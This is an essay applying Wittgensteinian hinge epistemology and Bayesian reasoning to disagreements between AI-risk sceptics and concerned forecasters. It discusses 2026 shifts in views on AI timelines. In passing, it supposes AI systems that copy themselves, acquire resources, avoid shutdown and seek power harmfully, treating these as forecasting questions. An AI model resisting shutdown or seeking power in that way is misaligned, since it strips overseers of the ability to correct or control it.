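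Suppose two cooks at sea level put a thermometer in a pan of boiling water, and it reads 97°C. One says the thermometer is wrong, because water boils at 100°C. The other says this water boils at 97°C. The first cook uses "water boils at 100°C" to check thermometers, while the second uses thermometers to check whether that proposition is true. Wittgenstein noticed that people can treat the same proposition in either way at different times. If "100°C" just means the temperature at which water boils at sea level, as it did for a long time, the second cook has misunderstood the term. If it doesn't, the cooks may disagree about the water.

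Wittgenstein also thought that certain false statements make it uncertain whether the speaker understands them. If a man with two hands insisted that he had never had any, we would wonder what he meant by "hand" before we asked for his evidence. A large enough difference in hinge commitments therefore starts to look like a difference in meaning, and a clash between them may be partly verbal.

Cohnitz raises the opposite problem, that a dispute over a bedrock word may be only a difference in meaning. He borrows a case from Chalmers in which humans and Martians look at two apples on a table. The humans count two objects, while the Martians count three because they think the two apples together make another object. They could settle this by agreeing that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But suppose each side insists that its own count is how many objects there *really* are. If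 existence is a bedrock concept, Chalmers's method allows this to be a substantive dispute.

Cohnitz thinks the humans and Martians may still be talking past each other. Each side may have its own primitive concept of existence, which the other can't acquire, so neither can draw the distinction that would end the argument. He calls this a deep conceptual disagreement. In a shallow one, people can clear up the confusion by distinguishing senses they all understand. He complains that Chalmers lets philosophical disputes "off the hook too easily", since they are usually about fundamental words. But Cohnitz accepts that his definitions don't tell us which disputes are deep, and that showing this would take independent evidence.

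A more general worry comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who denied that we can cleanly separate what is true because of what words mean from what is true because of how the world is. If he was right, we may be unable to say how much the second cook differs in what he believes about water and how much in what he means by "100°C". Calling any dispute verbal might then seem to rely on a distinction that nobody can make.

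Chalmers replies that he doesn't need such a line. Perhaps some possible pair of people could really disagree about any sentence, even "vixens are female foxes". Even so, James's campers would have had a verbal dispute about the squirrel, because they agreed about how everything moved. In his revised chapter, Chalmers adds that philosophers who reject the distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact often still talk about verbal disputes. A follower of Quine might instead say that a dispute is more verbal the less it affects people's other beliefs. But a dispute about one word can spread to many related words, while a factual disagreement about how many hairs Caesar had affects almost nothing else.

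These problems do little to weaken the diagnosis of disputes over AI risk. Cohnitz's problem is most serious when people expect all the same things to happen, as the humans and Martians do. The sceptics and the concerned group expected different things. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if METR or a similar group finds by 2030 that an AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. At a price of $10, the median concerned participant, who gave this a 25% chance, should be glad to buy the ticket, and the median sceptic, who gave it a 1% chance, should be glad to sell it. One of them will lose money, whatever concepts they use.

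Quine's worry applies mainly to partly verbal disputes. For example, some of the gap between the groups' dates for AI displacing humans may exist because they read the question differently, and there may be no exact answer to how much of the gap this explains.

### Signs of a hinge

Fogelin's and Pritchard's accounts suggest three signs that a commitment works like a hinge:

1. Its holder doesn't revise it in response to evidence that she admits is relevant.
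2. It determines what she will count as evidence.
3. She can't say what would overturn it.

None of these signs is enough alone. Someone may ignore relevant evidence out of stubbornness. A baseball fan's trust in the record book determines what he counts as evidence, but he could probably say what would shake it, such as proof that the scorers took bribes. And someone may be unable to say what would change her mind only because nobody has asked her. A commitment that shows all three signs is a much better candidate for a basic one.

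Rosenberg and colleagues describe the sceptics as "somewhat anchored" on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. This assumption is a generalisation from history, and "usually" allows for exceptions, so it doesn't look much like a hinge commitment. The sceptics also said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would make them more worried about AI, though theoretical arguments mostly left them unpersuaded. The most informative questions for them were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Both groups were willing to treat a finding by METR as more or less authoritative.

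It is less clear how far the sceptics would move. Blake, a sceptic, would barely raise his forecast of 0.2% if METR found the three abilities. He may be resisting evidence that he accepts as relevant, or he could reasonably think that most of the uncertainty is about other questions, such as whether an AI that can avoid being shut down would ever try to harm anyone.

Others would move further. For at least half of each group, the answer to some question would be at least 5–10% as informative as an oracle's answer about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%, and would raise that to 3.4% if some event happened and lower it to 0.4% if it didn't. But people can be wrong about what would change their minds. Most of the study's questions will have answers in 2030, when researchers could compare the changes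 people predicted with the ones they make.

The groups' attitudes to long arguments are more hinge-like. The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics tended to doubt that such arguments were much use for forecasting. A sceptic with that doubt won't be persuaded by another argument of the same kind, such as a careful case that almost any goal would lead an AI to seek resources. *What is Deep Disagreement?* (2018) considers the theory that deep disagreements are about fundamental principles of evidence instead of hinges. It finds that this theory does better overall than the hinge theory, though the evidence theory struggles to explain how varied deep disagreements are. On the evidence theory, the groups' difference over long arguments is a good candidate for a deep disagreement.

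But people can investigate how reliable long arguments are. Rosenberg and colleagues want to know whether the groups would differ in the same way in other debates, and whether people who trust theoretical arguments make more accurate forecasts. If those people turned out to have forecast AI much better than everyone else, a sceptic would have a reason of a kind she already accepts to trust such arguments more. This would be the sort of side-on change that Pritchard recommends. Similarly, a poor record should make the concerned group more cautious.

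### Or do they just start from different probabilities?

A simpler explanation is that the two groups reason in much the same way but start from different prior probabilities, the probabilities that people give to something before they see new evidence. Small differences can add up over a long argument. Both groups put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at about 90%. Suppose that three more things have to happen before there is a catastrophe, and that someone thinks each of them 61% likely, given the ones before. Someone else thinks each is 11% likely. They get

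0.88 × 0.61³ ≈ 20%, and 0.90 × 0.11³ ≈ 0.12%,

which are the medians that the two groups gave. Nobody in the study supplied the figures of 61% and 11%, and the real forecasts didn't come from this sum. But it shows that people who agree on how to reason can end up over 150 times apart by differing five- or sixfold at each of three steps.

Priors also affect how quickly people converge. By Bayes' rule,

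odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true / chance of it if the claim is false).

Suppose a sceptic and a concerned participant start from their groups' medians. They then see several independent pieces of evidence and agree that each is ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

| Pieces of evidence | Sceptic | Concerned | Gap in percentage points |
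|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 20% | 20 |
| One | 1.2% | 71% | 70 |
| Two | 11% | 96% | 85 |
| Three | 55% | 99.6% | 45 |

The gap more than quadruples before it starts to close, even though both people respond perfectly to the same evidence. So the groups' failure to converge in eight weeks is weak evidence about whether they had different hinges, especially as they were mostly exchanging arguments and not seeing new evidence. A hinge would behave more like a probability of exactly zero, which no evidence can raise, whereas the median sceptic's probability was 0.12%.

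This explanation leaves open where the priors come from. The sceptics compared AI with most of history, and the concerned group compared it with the arrival of humans among large mammals. Either side may soon run out of reasons for preferring its comparison, and Bayes' rule doesn't provide one. In that respect a prior can resemble a hinge. Unlike people with different hinges, though, people with different priors will eventually agree if they see enough evidence and give it similar weight. But the decisive evidence about an existential catastrophe may arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

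### Who changed their minds in November 2026

Some people have recently changed their views about AI a great deal. Patel (2026), who hosts a podcast on which AI researchers often appear, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. By "superintelligence" he means AI that is at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is less than Bostrom requires. A major reason for the change was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He also mentions debates and evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research.

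Patel has long argued that models are held back by how poorly they learn, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he still says that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor". But he has changed his mind about how much this matters. He now thinks many results in AI research can be checked, as in mathematics, so AI could become very good at it first and then fix its other weaknesses. He suggests measuring general progress by, for example, how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

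Patel's belief about timing therefore shows none of the three signs of a hinge. He changed it within months because of evidence, and he can say what further evidence would matter. His case suggests that somebody can stop expecting slow change in AI without adopting a new view of history. But we learn less from it about the sceptics and the concerned group, because they already agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, and a change of mind about when AI will surpass us doesn't settle whether it will destroy us.

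Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's November report on Anthropic, while many sceptics remained. METR found that AI is speeding up AI research. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), one of the sceptics, points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that this doesn't show how soon a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Progress in other fields may depend on collecting data in those fields. METR's report therefore gives people who expected AI to get stuck at that stage no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli's doubt is still open to evidence, because he names the step for which evidence is missing.

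Later that month, Patel hosted a debate between Ege Erdil, one of the critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of AI 2027. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. This is an ordinary disagreement about probability, and evidence four times as likely if Kokotajlo is right as if he is wrong would move Erdil from 20% to 50%. The two agreed that the difference isn't huge and that people need a serious plan either way.

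They also discussed how well future AI systems will treat us, and how relevant it is that today's mostly seem nice. That question is harder, because it depends on whether the behaviour of current systems is evidence about much more powerful ones. People can get some evidence by checking whether good behaviour carries over from each generation of models to the next, but they can't check it in a system capable of overpowering us until somebody has built one.
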